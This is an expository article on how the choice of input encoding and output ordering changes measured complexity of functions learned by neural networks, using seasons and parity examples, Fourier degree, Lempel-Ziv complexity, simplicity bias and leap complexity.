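# How input encoding affects the measured complexity of learned functions

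## What an input encoding is and how function complexity is measured

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match the labels of example items, such as photographs labeled with the names of animals or emails labeled as spam or not spam. The network takes only numbers as input, so somebody has to choose which numbers represent each item, and this choice is the input encoding.

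Neural networks often generalise, meaning they correctly label items outside the training examples, even though very many functions fit those examples and most of them are useless on other items. A popular explanation is that networks tend to learn the simple ones. Testing this requires a measure of simplicity, and both the measure and the network work on encoded items. The encoding can therefore change both how easily a network learns a function and how complex that function is measured to be.

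A function labels the four seasons by whether they are mild, giving spring and autumn 1 and summer and winter 0. Here are three ways to write the seasons down.

| Season | Label | Encoding A | Encoding B | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 00 | 00 | 1000 |
| Summer | 0 | 01 | 01 | 0100 |
| Autumn | 1 | 10 | 11 | 0010 |
| Winter | 0 | 11 | 10 | 0001 |

The same seasons and labels can be represented in several ways. In encoding A, the second bit alone determines the label, and the season is mild when that bit is 0. Encoding B swaps the codes of autumn and winter, so neither bit alone predicts the label, which is 1 exactly when the two bits agree. In a one-hot encoding, each season's vector has a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere, so the label is the sum of the first and third entries. One can also drop the codes and write the labels in a row, which gives 1010 in calendar order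 and 1100 in alphabetical order (autumn, spring, summer, winter).

### Items, encodings and learners

An *item* is whatever the function labels. An *encoding* is a rule that gives each item its own string or vector, called the item's code. Codes must be distinct because if spring and summer shared a code, no calculation on codes could give them different labels. A *re-encoding* is a one-to-one change from one encoding to another that leaves the items and their labels unchanged. Going from A to B is a re-encoding, and so is going from either to one-hot vectors.

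An input encoding e gives each item x a code e(x), and the network computes a function g on these codes. The function on items is f(x) = g(e(x)). If a re-encoding π turns each code c into π(c), the network must compute a different function on codes, g′(c) = g(π⁻¹(c)), to give each item the same label as before. This keeps f the same because g′(π(e(x))) = g(e(x)) = f(x). In the seasons example, g is "the second bit is 0" and g′ is "the bits agree". A complexity score usually measures the complexity of g, though people tend to report it as the complexity of f.

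A one-hot encoding of the four seasons uses four bits, which allow 16 strings, but only four of those strings represent a season. So f determines g at those four strings and not at the other twelve, though a network produces some output for all 16. If a complexity measure needs a value for every string, the analyst has to choose how to handle the other twelve, and different choices can give different scores.

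A *learner* is an architecture (the layout of the network's units and connections) together with its initialisation (the rule for drawing the starting weights) and its training procedure. The boundary between the learner and the encoding is a matter of convention. For example, many networks begin with a trainable lookup table that turns each input symbol into a vector, and this table could be counted as part of either. A workable rule is to count whatever stays fixed during training as part of the encoding and the trainable table as part of the learner.

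In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained two networks on the same data but encoded the inputs differently. Each input is a row of entries equal to −1, 0 or 1. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers, received the row as numbers, so −1 and 1 were opposites and 0 lay halfway between them. The Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, received it as a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. Here the list had three tokens, which were unrelated until training gave each one a vector. Only the Transformer was trained with weight decay and dropout, two standard guards against memorising the examples, and its learning rate was lower. Any difference in the networks' behaviour might therefore come from the architecture, the training settings or the input encoding.

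### The learner's encoding and the analyst's encoding

In a study of learned functions, the experimenter chooses how to encode the network's inputs. After training, the analyst chooses which encoding to use when writing down the learned function to measure its complexity, and this can differ from the encoding the network was given.

A network and the measure of its function's complexity can take very different inputs. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) study Boolean functions that map seven bits to one bit. The network takes in the seven bits of one input at a time, while the main complexity measure takes in a *truth table string*, which lists the function's outputs for all 2⁷ = 128 inputs. The input bits don't appear in this string, and only the order of the outputs reflects them. Valle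 Pérez and colleagues list the inputs in numerical order, and they acknowledge in an appendix that the order "is not a feature of the function itself".

In the seasons example, the encoding and the order in which the seasons are listed can be changed independently. Switching the network's input from encoding A to encoding B, while still listing the seasons in calendar order, gives the learner a new problem but leaves the string as 1010. Listing the seasons alphabetically, while keeping encoding A, changes the string to 1100 but leaves the network's inputs, weights and behavior unchanged.

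Listing the outputs in the numerical order of the codes makes their order depend on the encoding. Under A, the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 represent the seasons in calendar order, and the output string is 1010. Under B, the same codes represent spring, summer, winter and autumn, and the string is 1001. Switching from A to B and recomputing the score therefore changes both the learner's problem and the complexity measure, so an experimenter cannot tell how much of any new relation between them comes from the learner.

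### Complexity measures

Most measures of complexity count something in the written form of a function, and they differ in what they count.

The crudest measure depends only on how many inputs get each label. If a fraction p of the inputs get the label 1, the *entropy* of the Boolean function is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It reaches its maximum of 1 when the labels split evenly, as they do for the seasons. A seven-bit function with the label 1 on a single input has p = 1/128 and an entropy of about 0.07. Every arrangement of two 1s and two 0s, such as 1010 or 1100, has the same entropy. A long string 101010… therefore has the highest possible entropy despite its obvious pattern.

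*Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity* captures such patterns. It is the number of new phrases found when reading the string from left to right, where a phrase continues for as long as it copies earlier material. The alternating string only repeats itself after its first two symbols, so its count stays small however long it gets, whereas a record of coin flips keeps producing new phrases. Valle Pérez and colleagues average the counts from reading forwards and backwards, then multiply by the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. They assign constant strings the logarithm alone, so a constant function of seven bits has complexity log₂ 128 = 7.

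LZ complexity is used as a computable stand-in for *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object on a fixed universal machine (a computer that can run any program). A million alternating bits have low Kolmogorov complexity because a two-line loop can print them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. Stand-ins are needed because no algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. The choice of universal machine can change the value, but only by up to a constant that does not depend on the string.

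Another measure of a Boolean function's complexity is the number of operations in its *shortest formula*. Under encoding A, the formula for the mild seasons needs one operation, NOT b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are the two bits. Under B it needs four: (b₁ AND b₂) OR NOT (b₁ OR b₂). These counts assume that the only operations allowed are AND, OR and NOT. If "is equal to" is also allowed, B needs only one operation too. Valle Pérez and colleagues used the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard minimisation routine that looks for short formulas written as an OR of ANDs, so their count is relative to that form.

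*Fourier degree* is defined after replacing the bit 0 by 1 and the bit 1 by −1. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) calls this replacement an encoding, for both inputs and outputs. Any function of n such variables can be written as a polynomial in which no variable is squared, since x² = 1 for both 1 and −1. As O'Donnell explains in *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), this polynomial is unique because the 2ⁿ products of distinct variables (including the empty product, 1) span the space of functions, which has dimension 2ⁿ. The Fourier degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term with a nonzero coefficient.

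O'Donnell's opening example is the majority vote of three variables, which equals ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃ and so has degree 3. Bun (2022), in *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, uses degree as a measure of simplicity, with constants at degree 0 and single variables at degree 1. A function that depends on only k of its variables has degree at most k, and sometimes less. For example, "if x₁ then x₂, else x₃" depends on three variables but has degree 2. The function that identifies the mild seasons is −x₂ under encoding A, with degree 1, and −x₁x₂ under encoding B, with degree 2. Paren uses the opposite sign convention, with 0 as −1 and 1 as 1, which flips the signs of some coefficients but doesn't change the degree.

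Some measures count how often neighbours, meaning codes that differ in one bit, have different labels. *Average sensitivity* is the fraction of one-bit changes that change the label. For the seasons it is ½ under A, where only the second bit affects the label, and 1 under B, where flipping either bit always changes it. The *critical sample ratio*, in the version that Valle Pérez and colleagues use for Boolean functions, is the fraction of inputs with at least one neighbour that has a different label. It equals 1 under both encodings, so switching from A to B changes the average sensitivity but not the critical sample ratio.

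Inputs such as temperatures or pixel brightnesses are real numbers, and a function of them has no finite truth table, so its complexity is usually measured by *frequency* instead. Fourier analysis writes the function as a sum of sine waves, and the more weight the high-frequency waves have, the more complex the function counts as. As x goes from 0 to 1, sin(2πx) completes one cycle and sin(16πx) completes eight, so the second is more complex. In practice, researchers either apply Fourier analysis to outputs at evenly spaced inputs or measure how much the output varies along a path between two inputs. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) compares the two approaches. Frequency is measured in cycles per unit of input, so it depends on the encoding, which includes the choice of unit.

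### Simplicity bias and the prior over functions

To say that a network "prefers" some functions is shorthand for a statement about probabilities. Draw all the weights of a network at random, without any training, and the network computes some function or other. The *prior over functions*, P(f), is the probability that it computes f. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, write it as

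P(f) = ∫ 1[N(Θ) = f] P_par(Θ) dΘ,

where Θ stands for the weights, P_par for the distribution from which they come, N(Θ) for the function that the network computes with those weights, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. To estimate P(f) for seven-bit functions, Valle Pérez and colleagues draw weights, run the network on all 128 inputs, record the string, and repeat. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions of this kind, so even ten billion draws can only pick out functions whose probability is enormously above the average.

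This prior depends on both the network and the encoding. The random weights determine g, the function on codes, and P(f) is the probability that g(e(x)) = f(x) for every item x. For the function that picks out the mild seasons, P(f) is the probability that g computes "the second bit is 0" under encoding A, or "the bits agree" under encoding B. There is no reason to expect these two probabilities to be equal.

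*Simplicity bias* is a learner's tendency to produce functions that score low on a stated complexity measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues bound the probability of a function f by P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f)+b), where K̃ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and the constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. With a = 1, ten extra units of complexity lower the bound by a factor of 1,024. Because this is only an upper bound, a simple function may still have low probability.

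Even if a random network is more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one, it may not be likely to compute a simple function overall, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Mingard and colleagues therefore distinguish P(f), the probability that a random network computes a particular function f, from P(K), the probability that it computes some function of complexity K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K) while the number of functions rises as 2^K, the two cancel, and P(K) is about the same at every level of complexity.

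Authors also disagree on where the tendency comes from. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* describes it as a preference that exists "even before training", which is a claim about P(f). *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) attributes it to the learning dynamics, which tend to converge to functions that are simpler "in an appropriate sense".

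Unless we specify how simplicity is measured, the claim that networks prefer simple functions cannot be false. Sterkenburg (2026) explains why in *Solomonoff induction*. Suppose a learner produces four functions with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, and we name them with the binary words 0, 10, 110 and 111. The most probable function then has the shortest name, so the learner favours simplicity as measured by name length. We can construct such names for any probability distribution, rounding the lengths where necessary, even if the learner mostly produces gibberish. The claim has content only if we choose the measure of simplicity without first consulting the learner's probabilities.

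*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) defines complexity as the length of a hypothesis's description, which raises the question of what language to describe it in. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes the favoured predictors as "simple (structured, compressible, low-complexity)", as if the terms in brackets were interchangeable. Paren lists many other definitions of simplicity from the literature, including ones based on the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes, the number of parameters a model needs to learn the function, and low frequency, and reports that there is no consensus.

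Paren doubts that this matters much in practice, because all these measures track the information it takes to describe a function and so should mostly agree outside carefully constructed cases. That is plausible, but agreement between measures gives little protection against a change of encoding. When the seasons go from A to B, the Fourier degree, the formula length and the average sensitivity all rise together because all three work on the same two bits, so their agreement is evidence about g. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* lists three requirements for a useful measure: it should apply across tasks and architectures, be computable for large trained models, and be differentiable so that training can optimise it. A measure could meet all three and still give the mild seasons different scores under A and B.

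## Parity in four input encodings

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For three bits, the strings with parity 1 are 001, 010, 100 and 111. Flipping any single bit changes the parity, so the function has the highest possible average sensitivity. Researchers have long used it as a standard hard case for neural networks.

### One function, three formulas

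The Fourier degree uses an encoding that replaces each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1. In this encoding, the parity of three bits is the product x₁x₂x₃, which is −1 exactly when an odd number of the variables are −1. The formula has one term and degree 3.

To get the formula for 0/1 bits, replace each ±1 variable by 1 − 2x and convert the output back to 0/1 in the same way:

½[1 − (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂)(1 − 2x₃)] = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃.

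In 0/1 bits, the parity of three bits is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + 4x₁x₂x₃, which has seven terms. The string 111 correctly gives 3 − 6 + 4 = 1, and 110 gives 2 − 2 = 0. For n bits, every product of m different bits appears with coefficient (−2)^(m−1), so there are 2ⁿ − 1 terms, or 127 for seven bits. The degree is n in both 0/1 and ±1 bits, because replacing each ±1 variable by 1 − 2x never removes the longest product. Parity therefore looks far more complex in 0/1 bits than in ±1 bits when complexity is measured by the number of terms, but not when it is measured by degree.

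In arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, the parity of three bits is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, which has degree 1. The inputs are still 0/1 strings and only the arithmetic changes, so strictly speaking this is a different way to write formulas, not a different encoding. Some functions get no simpler, such as the function that is 1 only on 111, which is still x₁x₂x₃ and has degree 3.

### Running parities

A fourth description does change the codes. A lamp is initially off, and its one button, pressed at most once a minute, toggles it. Let x_k be 1 if the button is pressed in minute k, and let z_k be 1 if the lamp is on at the end of that minute. Then z_k is the parity of all the presses so far, z_k = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ x_k, where ⊕ (exclusive or) is addition modulo 2. The presses 110 give the lamp record 100, because the lamp goes on, then off, and stays off.

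The record of presses and the record of lamp states determine each other. Somebody pressed the button in minute k if and only if the lamp's state changed in that minute, so x_k = z_(k−1) ⊕ z_k, with x₁ = z₁. The lamp states are therefore a re-encoding of the presses. Similarly, encoding B of the seasons consists of the running parities of encoding A.

The parity of all n presses is the last lamp state, z_n. In ±1 form ⊕ becomes multiplication, so it is easy to translate every product of three press bits into lamp bits, with the same letters now standing for ±1 values:

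| Press bits | Degree | Lamp bits | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | z₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | z₁z₂ | 2 |
| x₃ | 1 | z₂z₃ | 2 |
| x₁x₂ | 2 | z₂ | 1 |
| x₂x₃ | 2 | z₁z₃ | 2 |
| x₁x₃ | 2 | z₁z₂z₃ | 3 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | z₃ | 1 |

Each code makes some functions look compound that are simple in the other. Both degree columns contain three 1s, three 2s and one 3, so the re-encoding only shuffles the degrees among the functions. For longer strings the exchange is uneven, because a single press depends on at most two lamp bits, while the last lamp state depends on all n press bits. Other functions also change degree. The majority vote of three presses has degree 3 in press bits but degree 2 in lamp bits, where it is ½(z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₂z₃ − z₃). Parity's truth table also changes, from 01101001 in press order to 01010101 in lamp order.

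The re-encoding matches press records to lamp records one to one, so if all eight press records are equally likely, all eight lamp records are too. A network trained on uniformly random lamp records therefore receives inputs with the same distribution as one trained on uniformly random press records, and the two tasks differ only in which label goes with each input.

### Why gradient descent struggles with parity

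Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The size of each adjustment depends on how strongly the label correlates with something the network already computes. For most functions, single inputs or small groups of inputs help predict the label, but for parity they do not. Someone who knows two of three random press bits still has only an even chance of guessing the parity.

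*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied *sparse parity*, where the label is the parity of k bits hidden among n, and the learner must find those bits. With uniform inputs, the product of any wrong set of bits has zero correlation with the label, even if the set contains all but one of the right bits, so a learner that guesses a set gets no feedback until the guess is exactly right.

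The problem is still easy for other algorithms. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and solving these equations by Gaussian elimination recovers the hidden set from a number of examples roughly proportional to n. The method works equally well on lamp records, because changing from presses to lamp states keeps the equations linear.

Barak and colleagues show that the initial gradient can reveal which bits determine the parity. If a single ReLU unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise, starts with all weights equal to 1, its average gradient for input i is proportional to the correlation between x_i times the label and a majority vote of the inputs. When the hidden set is the first two of five bits, the gradient has size 3/16 for each of the two relevant bits and 1/16 for each of the other three. This gap identifies the hidden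 set, but for k relevant bits out of n it shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples.

Barak and colleagues trained networks on every combination of n = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4, with 15 main network designs, three loss functions, three kinds of random starting weights and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. In every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials, except that transformers and the narrowest MLPs needed batches of 16 or more. The error usually stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly, although the weights had been drifting towards the solution throughout. On larger problems the number of steps grew faster than the small cases suggested.

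These experiments involve a few hidden bits. For parities of many bits, theorists had mostly proved that any algorithm of a broad class must fail on *some* parity, which leaves open whether it fails on a particular one, such as the parity of all the bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) settles this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent with a little Gaussian noise added at each step. The loss is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and −1 for one that computes the parity. Unless the network's width or the number of steps T is exponentially large in |S|, the number of bits in the parity, the loss after T steps is still within exp(−|S|/18) of 0 with high probability.

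The network could represent the parity, because |S| + 1 hidden units are enough, but training fails to find the right weights. For random Gaussian weights, the correlation between a unit's on/off switching and the parity is typically exponentially small in |S|, so the added noise outweighs the gradient and the weights move at random. With equal weights, the correlation falls much more slowly as |S| grows, which is why the all-ones start above gave a usable signal.

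The constants in the theorem are large. With 100 hidden units, 1,000 inputs and noise of standard deviation 0.1, one of its conditions alone requires a parity of about 800 bits, but in practice training fails on much smaller parities. The proof also doesn't cover ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from random examples.

When the same network, with the same starting weights, is given the lamp record instead, one of its inputs is the parity of all the presses. So |S| = 1, the theorem no longer applies, and the label correlates perfectly with that input.

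### Transformers, MLPs and noise

Some networks learn parity better than others, and input noise changes the comparison. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, flipped each input bit with some probability p but kept the label of the clean string. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, on the parity of four bits hidden among 20. They trained each architecture 300 times on 5,000 examples, with random starting weights and settings. Both did about equally well on clean data. With noise, both failed in a large fraction of runs, but Transformers reached 95% accuracy on clean inputs more often than LSTMs.

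Parity is an unusually favourable test of learning from noisy inputs. A noisy string has the same parity as the clean one whenever an even number of the four bits flip, which has probability ½(1 + (1 − 2p)⁴), or about 70% for p = 0.1. This probability is always at least half, so the best guess from noisy bits is their parity, and a learner that does as well as possible on noisy data learns the right function. Peters and colleagues point out that this is not typical. On 3,200 random functions that depend on only some of ten bits, Transformers got close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data but usually learned the wrong function for clean data. The best predictor from noisy bits tends to be less sensitive to single flips than the true function, and Transformers are also biased towards low-sensitivity functions.

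In one test, Peters and colleagues built a function for which a less sensitive alternative predicted noisy data almost as well, and Transformers learned the alternative. Adding a loss term that penalised low sensitivity let the Transformers learn the true function, but only if the researchers chose the term's strength carefully.

Sensitivity and the noise model both depend on the code. A single wrong entry in the press record changes the lamp record from that minute on, so independent errors in one code become correlated errors in the other. If each *lamp* bit had an independent 10% chance of error, the parity of the first four presses would be readable from one lamp bit with 90% accuracy instead of 70%. Peters and colleagues argue that with strongly correlated flips the best predictor can become more sensitive than the true function, reversing the pattern behind their explanation.

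Paren compared MLPs and Transformers on the parity of a random half of d bits. After 10,000 steps, the MLP could reliably learn parities up to d = 16 from 8,000 examples, and up to d = 22 from ten times as many. The Transformer also reached d = 16 with 8,000 examples, but more data made it worse. When every example was new, it failed beyond d = 10. Paren then repeated the Transformer runs with the number of steps set to 1.25 times the number of examples. For d = 18 the test accuracies were:

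| Training examples | 10,000 steps | Steps scaled with the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 0.537 | 0.494 |
| 8,000 | 0.757 | 0.705 |
| 24,000 | 0.549 | 0.610 |
| 80,000 | 0.501 | 1.000 |

With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the Transformer reached an accuracy of only 0.506 even on the training data, so it had not had time to fit them. With 100,000 steps, it learned the function perfectly, so the more varied data slowed training but did not prevent the model from learning the function. For 8,000 examples, both columns use 10,000 steps, so the difference between 0.757 and 0.705 roughly shows how much results vary between sets of runs.

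Paren also found that Transformers were hurt less than MLPs by mislabeled examples but more by longer parities. The comparison is confounded because the Transformer also had a different input encoding, different training settings and about 35 times as many parameters. Encoding the inputs as running parities (lamp bits) would not make these tasks easier on average. A parity of press bits, rewritten in lamp bits, contains z_j if and only if the original contains exactly one of x_j and x_(j+1), so a parity over a random half of the press bits becomes a parity over roughly a random half of the lamp bits.

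### Leap complexity

Parity is hard for gradient descent because its only term contains every relevant bit. A function that also has shorter terms can be much easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this difficulty with *leap complexity*, which is defined for a function written as a polynomial in ±1 variables. For a given ordering of the polynomial's terms, the leap is the largest number of new variables that any one term introduces. The function's leap complexity is the smallest leap over all orderings.

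The polynomial x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 1 because each term adds one variable to the one before, while the product x₁x₂x₃x₄ alone has leap 4. Both have degree 4, but a network can learn the sum in stages. It first learns x₁ from its correlation with the label, then x₁x₂ helps it learn x₂, and so on.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that for a function with leap L that depends on a few of d inputs, the number of training steps grows as d^(L−1), or as d if L is 1, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100, and ignoring constants, that is about 100 steps for the sum and a million for the product. The conjecture covers fully connected networks with rotationally symmetric starting weights that see a new example at each step, and it excludes some exceptional choices of coefficients. They prove a version for certain functions of Gaussian inputs, with restrictions on the training procedure.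 For bits they report simulations, including one in which a network with 300 hidden units learned the function x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄ in stages, with plateaus before it learned to use the four or five variables that the next term added.

Parity on n bits has leap n, even though its 0/1 formula begins with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and looks like a function that a network could learn in stages. The definition of leap requires terms that are uncorrelated with one another under the input distribution, but products of 0/1 bits are correlated (x₁ and x₁x₂ are often 1 together). In parity, the contributions of these products cancel exactly, leaving no correlation between the label and any single bit.

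Switching to lamp bits lowers the leap of the parity of the first four presses from 4 to 1, so under the conjecture the number of steps for d = 100 falls from about a million to about 100. The single press x₄ becomes z₃z₄, which raises its leap from 1 to 2, but the conjecture gives this learner about d steps in both cases.

The same change can make learning much harder for a different algorithm. CART builds a decision tree by splitting the data on one variable at a time, always choosing the split that helps most. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) finds that CART needs exponentially many examples in d for any function with leap greater than 1. In z₃z₄ neither variable helps on its own, so a function that CART can learn from one split in press bits becomes practically impossible for it to learn in lamp bits.

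Leap also depends on how often each input occurs. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.4 instead of ½, its ±1 value has mean 0.2, and the covariance between x₁ and x₁x₂x₃ is 0.2 × 0.2 × (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.04 instead of 0. Gradient descent can start learning from that small correlation. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) shows that after a small random perturbation of the uniform distribution, most sparse Boolean functions have leap 1, and a two-layer network can then learn them in time linear in d.

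Rotating independent Gaussian inputs with equal variance doesn't change their distribution. The polynomial is written in Hermite polynomials, such as x and x² − 1, which serve as the uncorrelated terms. For Gaussian inputs, leap counts each variable as many times as its degree, so x₁² − 1 has leap 2 although it involves one variable. This can't happen with ±1 bits, where x₁² is always 1.

Rotating the input axes can change a function's leap. The function x₁ + (x₂² − 1) has leap 2, because its second term brings in x₂ with degree 2. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, with u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, the first term becomes (u + v)/√2. This introduces both variables one at a time, so the leap drops to 1. Yet for a network with rotationally symmetric starting weights, the learning problem is the same in either set of axes. Abbe and colleagues therefore suggest a rotation-invariant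 version of leap for Gaussian inputs.

Fewer changes of encoding are harmless when the inputs are bits. Reordering the bits, or swapping 1 and −1 in some position, preserves both the uniform distribution and the distances between codes, so it leaves this learner's problem unchanged. Running parities preserve the distribution but not the distances. For example, the press records 000 and 100 differ in one place, while the corresponding lamp records, 000 and 111, differ in all three.

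### Whether ordinary bits are the natural code

The encoding can also determine what a network does with inputs unlike those in training. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) froze one input bit during training and let it vary afterwards. They propose that gradient descent tends to find the lowest-degree function that fits the training data, and the errors of their MLPs and Transformers were close to what this predicts. Suppose such a learner sees only spring, which is mild, and summer, which is not. Both encodings set the first bit to 0 for these two seasons, so the lowest-degree rule that fits is "mild if the second bit is 0". This rule correctly classifies autumn as mild and winter as not mild under encoding A, but gets both wrong under encoding B.

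The hardness of a particular parity therefore depends on both the function and its encoding. Shoshani and Shamir note that any single function is trivially easy for an algorithm that just returns it, so a hardness result for one function must specify the learner. It must also specify the encoding, for the same reason. A network on lamp records is equivalent to a network on press records with a fixed first stage that computes running parities, which makes the parity of all the presses easy to learn. Some architectures, such as certain quantum circuits, favour parity without such a stage.

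Hardness results for all parities at once depend less on the encoding. The classic result applies to algorithms that learn only from approximate averages over the data, and it relies on different parities being uncorrelated. Correlations are averages over items, so re-encoding the items doesn't change them. Under any encoding, such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn some parity of the original bits, and the encoding affects only which parities are hard.

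A claim about a function's difficulty means little if the encoding can depend on the answer, because one could make the label itself the first bit of each code and call every function easy. Goodman's grue raises the same worry about predicates. Running parities do not depend on the hidden set, and computing them takes only n − 1 exclusive-or operations. Ordinary bits may seem the more natural code, but either can be natural, depending on what is being studied. Someone investigating the button would record presses, while someone investigating the electricity bill would record whether the lamp was on.

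In the uniform experiments above, the data do not show which record is natural, because the press bits and the lamp bits are both strings of independent fair coin flips. The press bits are special only because the experimenter used them to write the rule for the labels and, in the noisy experiments, to add the errors. Real data can be more informative. If somebody presses the button in only one minute out of ten, the press bits are still independent, but successive lamp bits are usually equal. That is a good reason to treat the presses as the separate facts and the lamp states as their accumulated effect. This evidence is specific to one source of data, so it has to be gathered for each source before a result about parity in ordinary bits can be applied there.

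## Lempel-Ziv complexity and the order in which inputs are listed

Changing a learner's inputs from presses to lamp states can make a hard problem easy. A function's LZ complexity also depends on the order in which the analyst lists its outputs. Studies of random networks on seven-bit functions list them in numerical order of the inputs, from 0000000 to 1111111, and another order often gives a different score.

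### The parsing rule

Valle Pérez and colleagues use a rule that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It cuts a string into phrases from left to right. Each phrase starts at the first unread symbol and grows one symbol at a time until it no longer matches a piece that starts at an earlier position. The earlier piece may overlap the phrase itself. If the string ends while the phrase still has a match, the leftover counts as a phrase.

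When the inputs are listed in numerical order, the parity of three bits gives the string 01101001. The first 0 and the first 1 are both new, so each is a phrase. The next phrase is 10, because 1 has already occurred but 10 has not. The phrase after that is 100, because 1 and 10 have both occurred but 100 has not. The final 1 is left over and counts as the fifth phrase, so the parse is 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1.

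A binary string of eight symbols has at most five Lempel-Ziv phrases. Unless the string is constant, both 0 and 1 have occurred by the end of the second phrase, so every later phrase has at least two symbols, except possibly a leftover at the end. At most six symbols remain after the second phrase, so they form at most three more phrases.

If a phrase can overlap the earlier text it copies, 01010101 parses as 0 | 1 | 010101. The third phrase copies from the start of the string and continues into its own symbols. Longer alternating strings also have three phrases.

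### Parity in four orders

A *Gray code* lists inputs so that each differs from the one before it in a single bit, as in 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. The analyst could also list the inputs by their number of ones (000, then 001, 010 and 100, then 011, 101 and 110, then 111), or put all inputs with output 0 before all inputs with output 1. The last column gives the count for the parity of seven bits, whose string has 128 symbols.

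| Order of inputs | String for three bits | Parse | Phrases, three bits | Phrases, seven bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 01101001 | 0, 1, 10, 100, 1 | 5 | 13 |
| Gray code | 01010101 | 0, 1, 010101 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of ones | 01110001 | 0, 1, 110, 001 | 4 | 7 |
| Sorted by output | 00001111 | 0, 0001, 111 | 3 | 3 |

Reversing any of these strings only swaps its 0s and 1s, so the forward and backward counts agree, and the score is the count times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. The scores are 15, 9, 12 and 9 for three bits, and 91, 21, 49 and 21 for seven bits. A string with only two phrases is either constant or a run of one symbol followed by a single different one, so a balanced function, one with as many 0s as 1s, needs at least three phrases. Three-bit parity has this minimum count in Gray order and the highest possible count in numerical order.

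An experiment by Mingard and colleagues gives a sense of how large a change from 91 to 21 is. They trained two kinds of network, one with a strong simplicity bias and one with a weaker bias, on 100 of the 128 inputs of a target function. In 10,000 samples, the strongly biased network found no functions that scored above about 70, and the weakly biased network found none below about 70. Changing the listing order moves parity's score from above this value to below it.

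A press record has a 1 wherever the lamp's state changed, so listing the lamp records in numerical order (000, 001, 010, 011, ...) puts the corresponding press records in Gray code order (000, 001, 011, 010, ...). Listing press records in Gray order therefore produces the same string as re-encoding the presses as lamp states and listing those in numerical order. A reader cannot tell from the score alone whether somebody changed the encoding or only the order of the list.

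A reordering of the inputs that simplifies one function complicates another. The function that returns the last of three bits gives 01010101 in numerical order, which has three phrases, and 01100110 in Gray order, which has four. Any reordering maps the 2¹²⁸ possible strings one to one onto themselves, so the number of functions at each score stays the same and only their scores are reassigned.

Sorting the inputs by output is the extreme case. There are about 2.4 × 10³⁷ balanced functions of seven bits, and sorting gives all of them the same string, 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, with a score of 21. This string shows only how many inputs have each label, which is also all that entropy measures. The rest of the information about the function is in the order of the inputs.

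### What an ordering costs

Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that input order may affect LZ complexity, but they say the effect is negligible for "low-complexity input orderings", such as the numerical order they use. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), the preprint of their 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues add that a much more complex ordering would change the scores, but those scores would not capture the true complexity of the data, because specifying the ordering would itself take more bits.

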